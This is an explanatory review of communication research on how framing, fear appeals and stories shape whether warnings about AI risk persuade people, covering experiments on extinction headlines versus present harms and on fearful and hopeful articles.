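# How framing and story structure affect whether warnings about AI risk persuade

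## How a warning about AI is supposed to persuade, and how its effect is measured

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from researchers, campaign groups, journalists and the heads of companies that build AI systems. Some concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Others concern present harms, which people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Anyone who writes a warning has to decide which harm to name, whom to quote, how frightening to be and whether to argue or tell a story. Communication researchers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly on other subjects such as smoking, HIV and nuclear power. Their concepts apply to AI fairly easily, but their results apply less easily because much of the research deals with dangers that individuals can reduce themselves,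 for example by wearing sunscreen or using a condom.

### Two kinds of framing

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue a message stresses, and so which considerations its audience applies to it. Researchers use the word for two different practices.

Equivalency framing presents the same facts in different words. In a classic 1981 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.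 The programmes were the same, but 78% of this group chose the gamble.

Emphasis framing changes which facts the audience hears. An article about AI and extinction and an article about AI and layoffs describe different things, and a reader could accept both. Most messages about AI use emphasis framing. An equivalency frame describes the same fact in different words, such as "a 10% chance of disaster" and "a 90% chance of avoiding one". Campaigners could use these frames for AI too, but they are usually choosing which danger to talk about.

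People who answer differently after two equivalent wordings are being inconsistent, but people who answer differently after two articles with different contents may simply have learned different things. With such articles, it is hard to tell whether the harm described, the tone, the quoted expert or the amount of information caused the difference.

Audiences also bring their own frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) treats frames as sociologists do, as shared schemas through which people make sense of events. The researchers combined 57 interviews with AI professionals with a computer analysis of about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. They found three recurring disputes, over how developers make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or more like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. Citing older research on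 social movements, they explain that a frame spreads when it has "resonance", meaning that it fits people's everyday experience or cultural heritage, and that groups join a movement most readily when its grievances match their own interests. That is a reason to talk about jobs to a trade union and about children to parents. However, the researchers studied how frames circulate and did not test whether any of them changes people's minds.

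### Fear, and whether anything can be done

Many warnings about AI are fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) reviews an early theory by the psychologist Irving Janis, who held that fear helps persuasion up to a point and hurts it beyond that. People who feel too little fear don't act, while those who feel too much deny the message or downplay the threat. It is hard to know where that point lies. The communication researcher Kim Witte offered an answer in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Her extended parallel process model explains why some experiments had found that more fear increased persuasion while others had found that it backfired. According to the model, the result depends on what people believe they can do about the threat.

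Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the process as two judgements. People first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. The belief that both are true is called perceived efficacy.

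People who think they can cope with a threat try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. Those who think they cannot cope try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat, or reacting against the message as an attempt to manipulate them. The size of the threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, while perceived efficacy, or how able they feel to cope, determines which kind of response they have. When a message contains no recommendation, people rely on past experience and prior beliefs, which may be limited for a new technology.

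Witte's predictions fit in a two-by-two table, here with some of her own examples.

| | Low perceived efficacy | High perceived efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low perceived threat** | No response (water fluoridation, saccharin) | No response (bicycles, home swimming pools) |
| **High perceived threat** | Fear control: avoidance, denial, reaction against the message (nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste) | Danger control: changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour (aviation, high construction work) |

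She took the hazards from earlier research on how laypeople see risk, and she grants that the fit is imperfect. Two of her cases illustrate the model. In 1988 US health and environmental authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because few thought that radon threatened them. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments made a different mistake by reassuring their publics that domestic reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Most were asking about efficacy, since 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if an accident happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity.

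The model also explains Janis's peak. When perceived efficacy is high, more threat always brings more acceptance. When it is very low, people reject the message from the start. In between, acceptance rises with the threat until the threat seems to outweigh the remedy, which Witte calls the critical point, and then people give up. On this account, a writer who makes an AI catastrophe sound larger and more certain, while still offering a petition as the remedy, risks pushing readers past that point.

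The model fits warnings about AI imperfectly. Nobody can take a personal precaution against human extinction. The remedy has to be collective, such as a licensing law, a treaty or a pause in development, so a reader has to believe both that the measure would work and that one vote or letter could help bring it about. The second belief is hard to instill. The model's categories also fit politics poorly. Witte classes angry protest by people who live beside a reactor as a way of managing fear, and so as a failure of the message, but a group that wants a pause in AI development might regard the same kind of protest as the goal of its message.

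The evidence for Witte's model is also mixed in health, the field it was developed for. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) tested three versions of an online Red Cross and Red Crescent federation course on preventing chronic disease. One contained only the threat, one put the threat before advice on coping, and one put the advice first. The 230 participants analysed, mostly Mexicans, had been randomly assigned to a version. The versions did not differ significantly on any outcome. Participants with higher perceived efficacy intended to change more, as Witte's model predicts, but they also showed more denial, which it does not predict. The groups were too small to reveal effects below medium size. The study also measured perceived efficacy but did not manage to change it, so higher efficacy may have strengthened intentions or the reverse.

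Still, meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that fear appeals persuade on average and that adding advice on coping helps. The model's recommendation to offer a credible remedy is therefore probably sound, but its prediction that warnings without one will backfire is less certain.

### How stories persuade

A warning can also take the form of a story, whose persuasive effect is usually explained by attention more than fear. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define transportation as absorption into a story, with attention, mental imagery and feeling all focused on its events. An absorbed reader loses touch with some of the outside knowledge that people use to test an argument, and so argues back less. The story may also come to feel like the reader's own experience, and the reader may grow attached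 to characters and adopt their beliefs.

To test this, Green and Brock wrote a 15-item questionnaire on absorption and gave students "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. In three experiments, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's implications, for instance that such violence is common. The differences were modest. In the largest experiment, with 274 students, the more and less absorbed readers differed on the violence questions by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. In another experiment, 69 students went back through the text and circled "false notes", passages that did not ring true. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half.

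These three experiments don't show whether absorption makes readers less critical or whether readers who notice fewer flaws become absorbed more easily. Green and Brock tried to raise or lower absorption by giving readers instructions, but mostly failed because the story gripped people regardless. In a fourth experiment, with a different story and 258 students, some readers had to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. This lowered their absorption, and their beliefs moved less towards the story.

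Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Some students were told that the murder story was a newspaper report, some that it was a short story, and some that it was a physician's dream, and all three groups became about equally absorbed. This matters for scenarios of future AI, which are neither reports nor quite fiction. But about a third of the readers in that experiment could not correctly recall whether the story was presented as true. In the smaller study, with 69 students, those who did remember were more persuaded on two of the four belief measures when the story was presented as fact. Green and Brock also caution that their story was realistic because it had happened, an advantage that a story about machines taking control does not have.

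Walter Fisher, a communication scholar, saw audiences as more critical, judging any story by its coherence and its fidelity. *Storytelling*, a University of Minnesota textbook chapter, describes these as whether the story "hangs together" and whether it "rings true". In the broad sense, narrative coherence means both that the events follow from one another and that they fit what the audience already believes. A story in which a familiar chatbot leads to human extinction has trouble with both, because the steps between are technical and easy to skip, and nothing in the reader's life resembles the ending. Extra detail may help connect the events, but it also introduces the conjunction effect, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a bare one when it is less probable.

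First Look's *Narrative Paradigm*, a guide for students, summarises critics' objections that Fisher's theory leaves no room for people to be swayed by something unfamiliar or radically different. An extinction story has to sway people in just this way. If Green and Brock are right, it can do so when the audience becomes absorbed enough to stop checking it.

### How large the effect of a story is

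Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled the experiments available at the time. The correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was .17 for beliefs (37 studies, 7,376 people), .19 for attitudes (40 studies, 7,132 people), .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour. With groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 corresponds to a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The correlation for behaviour is the highest, but it comes from only five studies with 978 people, so it doesn't show that behaviour is easier to change than belief.

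*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a narrower review covering only health messages, reports a smaller average correlation of .063 across 25 studies. Stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print, the form many AI warnings take.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, covers 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people. It includes only film, television, radio and podcasts, so it provides no evidence about print. In the 63 comparisons of a story with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. The average was 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. The effects lasted beyond a day, but they shrank in nearly every study that followed up with the same people more than once.

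Stories persuade better than no message, but it is less clear whether they persuade better than a plain argument. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of a story with a non-narrative message of equivalent content. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers suspect that the main advantage of stories may be in getting people to watch at all, but the experiments comparing the two formats couldn't test that because none let people choose what to watch.

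### From belief to mobilisation

A warning about AI can have several effects, so saying that it "worked" is too vague. It may convince someone that AI poses a serious risk, and then make them worry about it. It may raise the issue's salience, which is how high the person ranks it among the problems that matter. It may lead them to support a policy, such as licensing or a pause. Finally, it may mobilise them to sign a petition, donate, write to a representative, protest or change their vote. Each step requires something that the previous one does not supply, but people can skip steps. For example, someone may sign a petition because a friend asked.

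A person can believe in a danger without worrying about it, because it seems far off or, as Witte would predict, because thinking about it is unbearable. Worry also need not raise AI's salience, meaning its priority relative to other issues. People can say they are very worried about AI and about everything else, but when they rank issues, AI moves up only if another issue moves down. The evidence on stories may be thinnest for priorities. Only four of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues pooled measured them, and although the average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, the true effect could well be zero. Rahmani and colleagues kept priorities separate from opinions because the importance people give an issue can change while their opinions about it stay the same.

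Policy support differs from how highly people rank AI as an issue. Agreeing with a proposal in a survey commits people to nothing, so support can be high among those who hardly ever think about AI. Two people may also both rank AI first and want opposite policies. Mobilisation takes time, sometimes money, and some hope that one person's effort counts, so low perceived efficacy can stop people from acting even if it didn't weaken the warning's earlier effects.

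Different steps in persuasion may call for different kinds of message. The meta-analysis *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* finds statistics better suited to changing beliefs and attitudes, which mainly involve thought, and stories better suited to changing intentions, which have more to do with feeling. It advises health campaigners to choose evidence according to their goal.

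Losses between steps also limit what a study can detect. Suppose a message convinces 100 of 1,000 readers, 30 of those come to see AI as a top problem, and three of the 30 write to a politician. A survey of ordinary size would easily detect the 100 who were convinced but miss the three who wrote. Researchers therefore know much more about belief and worry than about action.

### What the main research designs can show

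In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign people by chance to read one message, another, or none, and then compare their answers. This is the best way to show that a message caused a change, because on average the groups differ in nothing else. It does not show how well the message works when people can ignore it or hear opposing arguments, or whether the effect lasts a month. The setting can matter, as the studies that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed suggest. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories, 0.28 online and 0.11 in the field, where the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Some message tests do not measure change. In best-worst scaling, for example, people pick the most and least convincing of several messages.

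A before-and-after survey asks the public, or the same panel of people, the same questions before and after an event such as a book launch or a public warning. Unlike most experiments, it can capture real exposure and news coverage. But the result also reflects everything else that happened between the two dates, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of any change the warning caused.

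In a focus group, a handful of people discuss a message with a moderator. The discussion can reveal why a message fails, for example which word puts people off, where they stop following a story, or which remedy they find laughable. It can also turn up objections that survey writers had not thought to ask about. But it cannot show how common those reactions are, and one confident talker can sway the rest of the group.

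## Extinction headlines and concern about present harms: three experiments from 2024

Many people who work on present harms object to extinction warnings, even persuasive ones, because they think the warnings draw attention away from what AI is already doing. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, has two forms. In the individual form, someone who reads about extinction becomes less concerned about bias, misinformation or job loss. In the institutional form, funders, editors, legislators and regulators give extinction the money and time that present harms would otherwise have received, even if the public's concerns do not change.

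Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the individual form on 10,800 people and found little support for it. Their results are less clear-cut than the title suggests and have little bearing on the institutional form.

### What participants read and rated

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Nobody took part in more than one study.

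Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines with lead texts, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate risks, or about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ among the three groups that read them.

Reading a few headlines is much less exposure than reading a whole article or book. The experiments also add an extinction message to what people already know about AI. In a newspaper, an extinction story may replace one about biased software, which is closer to what the critics fear.

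In Study 1, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they later suspected that the question mixed different judgements, since someone can think that AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't. In Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did), both rated from 1 to 10. Study 3 included all three measures, with capability rated on both scales.

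Separating likelihood from impact matters for the distraction hypothesis because extinction headlines could lower the perceived impact of present harms without lowering their perceived likelihood. A reader might remain just as sure that AI systems discriminate, yet come to see discrimination as minor compared with the end of humanity.

### The effects of the extinction headlines

The table gives the effects Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read the extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

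| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
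| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. A five-point scale has four steps, so a rise of 0.25 covers about 6% of its range. The rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale in the same study covers about 3%. The size of the best-supported effect in the three studies therefore depends partly on how many points the scale had, and the effect appears on the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust. They give no corresponding figures in the text of the article for whether the headlines made existential harm seem more likely within ten years, or more significant if it came.

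Most of the changes in how people saw present harms are the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. After reading about extinction, people in Study 1 thought AI more capable of causing present harms too. The exception is in Study 2, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 while their perceived likelihood rose. This is roughly the pattern to expect if extinction makes other problems look small.

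The headlines also did little to change which harms people took most seriously. In Study 3, participants in every group rated existential harms well below present harms on capability and likelihood. They rated the two about equally on impact, even though human extinction would presumably be worse than present harms such as biased hiring. The scale may have had too little room at the top, or people may struggle to rate the significance of something they don't expect to happen. The low ratings for extinction fit other message tests whose results favour nearer harms, such as those in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

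### What the adjustment for many hypotheses does

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data (18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3). Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Under that rule, 69 tests would produce three or four significant results on average even if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting the p-values corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but it doesn't change the estimated effects.

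Seven of the ten effects in the table are significant before the adjustment, and three remain significant after it. All three are increases on the five-point capability question, two for existential harm and one for present harms. The adjustment weakens evidence on both sides of the dispute, since neither the rise in likelihood in Study 2 nor the fall in impact remains significant.

The fall in impact narrowly misses the significance threshold, at 0.051, but it isn't a clear failure because the evidence would be practically the same at 0.049. The fall would probably have counted as significant if the study had tested fewer hypotheses. Adjusting for the number of hypotheses protects against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, which is a drawback when testing for a harmful side effect.

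Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall. With more participants and the same impact question, Hoes and Gilardi found a small rise of 0.11. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. The two studies also differed in design. Half of the people in Study 2 lived in the United Kingdom, and each rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms. Everyone in Study 3 lived in the United States and rated every statement. The fall could be real for British readers or for particular harms, although chance seems the simpler explanation.

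The results therefore support a weaker claim than the article's title. The experiments produced no consistent evidence that extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, and any reduction in Study 3 was small at most. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

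### Belief, priority and action

In the same press release, Gilardi said that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The three main measures record beliefs about what AI could do, what it will do and how much that would matter, which is not quite the same as worry.

The ratings also don't capture salience, since participants could rate every harm highly, whereas an hour spent thinking about extinction can't be spent on anything else. A forced ranking would be a harder test of the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and asked about the importance of other societal issues, but the article reports neither result.

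Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed a petition. In Study 2 they added questions on support for AI governance and policies. These outcomes would show whether believing more in an existential threat led to policy support or mobilisation, but the published article reports results only for beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive.

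### Longer texts about other dangers

Three other experiments used longer texts. Two of them measured policy support, though neither used a text devoted to extinction.

*Science Communication* published the first study in 2025. The researchers surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States in May 2024, the same month as Study 2. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on how AI would make them worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80, while the positive one raised them by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article did not reduce support for regulation.

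The negative article also lowered trust in science by 0.22 and raised agreement by 0.31 that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. A warning about everyday harms made people more cautious about technology in general. Since each article combined several arguments, it is unclear which one caused these effects. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, so the results apply to people who gave it some attention.

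The other experiment with policy measures concerned AI's effect on the environment. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, based on answers from 2,142 people in the United States. Participants read a short text on how AI saves energy, one on how much energy it consumes, or nothing. Whether the researchers attributed the text to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

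On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points (p = 0.027). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence that the text changed support for regulation is much weaker than the evidence that it changed beliefs.

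In both experiments, the negative texts moved beliefs about AI's effects by 13% to 15% of the scale, but support for regulation by only about 3%. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ, but it fits the idea that only part of a change in belief carries over to support for policy. If the same is true of extinction headlines, their smaller effect on belief might change support for policy very little.

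The environmental experiment also offers evidence on the reverse question, whether reading about a present harm reduces other worries about AI. People who read about AI's energy use rated its effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did. They also expected worse effects on their own lives and work, but those two results disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out their control variables. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Hoes and Gilardi's abstract, proposes that one worry about AI tends to bring others with it, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. The lower ratings for humanity support this view, as does the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, though neither effect is large.

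A third experiment came closer to testing a warning about catastrophe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as a system that "thinks", affects readers' views, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they had a further group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. They analysed 97 people in this group, comparing each person's answers before and after reading.

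Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. After the Doomsday packet, people viewed AI's impact on society less positively, with a Bayes factor of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of a change. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (about 37 to 1). Their combined answers on whether AI would match or replace human workers did not shift (7 to 1 in favour of no change). The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to extinction.

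The result on work counts slightly against both distraction and spillover, because alarming material did not change views on a nearer concern. But the questions were about whether AI doctors and teachers would be as good as human ones and which people would prefer, so they don't measure worry about losing a job. The result on safety testing is also weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues used different questions on that subject before and after the reading, always in the same order, and did not compare the Doomsday group's changes with those of a control group, so some of the shift may come from the questions. The finding on society's overall prospects is stronger because they asked the same question both times.

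### Why the institutional form remains open

The critics' argument is mostly about institutions. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed what they saw as the real threats, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They contrasted these with the extinction risk described in a one-sentence statement that hundreds of industry leaders had signed that year.

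Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles by such critics. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. Together these effects distract from the harms of current systems.

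None of the four requires ordinary people to become less worried about bias. A minister can spend a year on a treaty about superintelligence while voters remain as concerned about deepfakes as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also didn't ask participants to divide budgets, choose front-page stories or draft bills. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise interpret the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, which leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

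Critics have kept making the institutional argument. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* responded that talk of uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its owners, and pointed to the Israeli army's reported use of a system called Lavender to draw up target lists in Gaza. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts and leave critics out or label them sceptics. Both complaints might be right even if public concern about present harms is high and rising.

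The critics might also be wrong. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk) argue that the critics have not shown cause and effect. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the surge in AI investment and the spread of talk about extinction. Many academics and others with no stake in the companies signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. More money for AI could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

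Events in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of publicity about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group until then. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms.

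None of these cases shows what governments and foundations would have done without the warnings. To find out, researchers would need to compare budgets, hearings and staff time across places or periods with different amounts of extinction talk, and separate its influence from that of the general surge of interest in AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which is critical of such talk, argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are doing now, but it also welcomes the alarm of autumn 2026 for getting more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. Whether that helps people facing present harms depends on what the resulting laws cover.

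## A frightening article, a hopeful one and a mixed one

For her dissertation, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, varied the emotion of articles about catastrophic risks from AI while keeping the subject the same, whereas Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines. She summarised the dissertation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users often write about AI risk. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none of them.

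All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article dealt only with these risks. The hopeful article drew attention to promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported the emotions they had felt while reading and answered questions about the risk, two policies and their own plans.

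### Effects on perceived risk, policy support and engagement

| Outcome | What participants answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How high the existential risk from AI is, from 1 to 7 | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one |
| Support for regulation | Whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly |
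| Support for a pause | Whether to halt certain AI development for six months | The fearful article raised it most |
| Engagement | Whether they would seek information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly |

The fearful article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% in the control group to 9%, or from roughly 6 people to 27 in groups of about 300. It also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level.

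Reading any of the articles seems to have affected support for regulation more than which one people read. According to an automatic summary posted under Johanna's article, the hopeful appeal created greater support for regulation, but her results don't establish that because the gap between the articles could easily be chance. Nor do they show that the articles worked equally well, since an experiment of this size would often miss a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

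### What fear, hope and credibility contributed

Johanna also used mediation analysis, which divides a message's effect into steps, such as from article to feeling and from feeling to opinion. The articles raised perceived risk mainly through fear. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

Fear also predicted support for regulation, but average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, at least partly because they found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. Fearful readers were more supportive of the pause, while hopeful readers were less supportive. Both fear and hope went with stronger intentions to read or talk about the subject.

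The result on the pause suggests that hope differs from perceived efficacy. Readers who believe a regulator would work have a reason to support one, while those who believe capable people are already dealing with the danger may feel just as hopeful but have less reason to support stopping development. A campaign for a pause could therefore lose support by reassuring readers in general terms, even if it would gain support by explaining how a pause would work.

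These explanations are less certain than the effects of the articles themselves, because the study randomized which article people read but not how afraid they became. People who already wanted a pause may have found the same article more frightening.

In Witte's model, frightened people accept a message if they think the remedy will work and otherwise defend themselves against it. This fits the finding that perceived efficacy was associated with support for regulation. But the fearful article offered little remedy, so the model predicts that its readers would deny the threat or avoid the subject. Instead, they rated the risk highest and became more willing to read and talk about it. Their doubts about the article's credibility might reflect some of the defensiveness Witte described, or readers might have noticed that the article was one-sided.

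The mixed article's results are also hard to explain with the model. The article described a threat and then a way of dealing with it, which is close to what Witte recommends, yet it did not produce the highest perceived risk or the most support for either policy. However, the survey questions themselves described a regulator and a pause, so even people in the fearful group had read about a remedy by the time they gave their opinion on it. A better test would use four articles that pair a strong or weak threat with a credible remedy or none, and are otherwise the same.

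Johanna's study has other limits. It used only one article for each emotion, and a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that some other property of the articles could have caused the differences. She acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analyses, and she asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The dissertation was unpublished when she posted the summary. The study measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did, and people who say they will start a conversation about AI within six months may never do so.

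A smaller pilot study by Noah Wilson adds little evidence. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk and asked how it had affected them. After about three minutes of reading, 79% reported more concern, and about the same share reported more support for federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest on both questions, but the differences between the texts were not significant. The study had no control group, a fifth of the participants were friends and family, and people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it affected them.

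### Fear appeals in other fields

Researchers have tested the combination of threat and remedy far more often on dangers other than AI, and they still disagree. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a decades-old dispute over whether fear appeals improve attitudes and behaviour or mostly trigger defensive reactions. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tried to settle it by pooling 248 samples totalling 27,372 people, on subjects including smoking, cancer and road safety.

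On average, people who received the more frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to its position than the comparison groups, on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that the recommended action would work or that the audience could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. These results contradict the strong version of Witte's prediction, that frightening people without offering a remedy backfires, but support the weaker version, that a remedy makes fear more persuasive. Johanna's study found a similar pattern, in which the fearful article persuaded people but efficacy helped.

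Most of this comparison is between different studies, which may also differ in subject, audience or quality. But some researchers varied efficacy within a single study. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, the more threatening message had no effect (−0.01) on 277 people who received little assurance about the remedy and a large effect (0.81) on 278 who received more assurance.

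In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did no better than moderate fear. The estimated difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), which supports neither Janis's idea that too much fear backfires nor the idea that more fear is always better. The result suggests that someone warning about AI has little to gain from making an already alarming text more alarming.

The kind of threat may matter more. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but may have had no effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's personal risk changed behaviour too. The difference between the two kinds of message is uncertain, because the ranges for their effects on behaviour overlap. Human extinction is extremely severe, but readers may not feel that it is likely to happen to them.

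Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but their conclusion is about averages. Results varied widely, and many individual samples moved away from the message's position. The average effect was smaller in samples from the general population (0.14) than in samples of university students (0.34), though the ranges again overlap.

Fear does not always lead to changed behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 studies with 3,044 people. Seeing a threatening message correlated strongly with feeling afraid (.64), but its correlation with driving outcomes was .03 and not significant. Only four of the 13 studies measured fear, so the two figures come mostly from different experiments. Many of the driving outcomes were intentions, so the weak result can't be explained only by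 people failing to act on what they intended.

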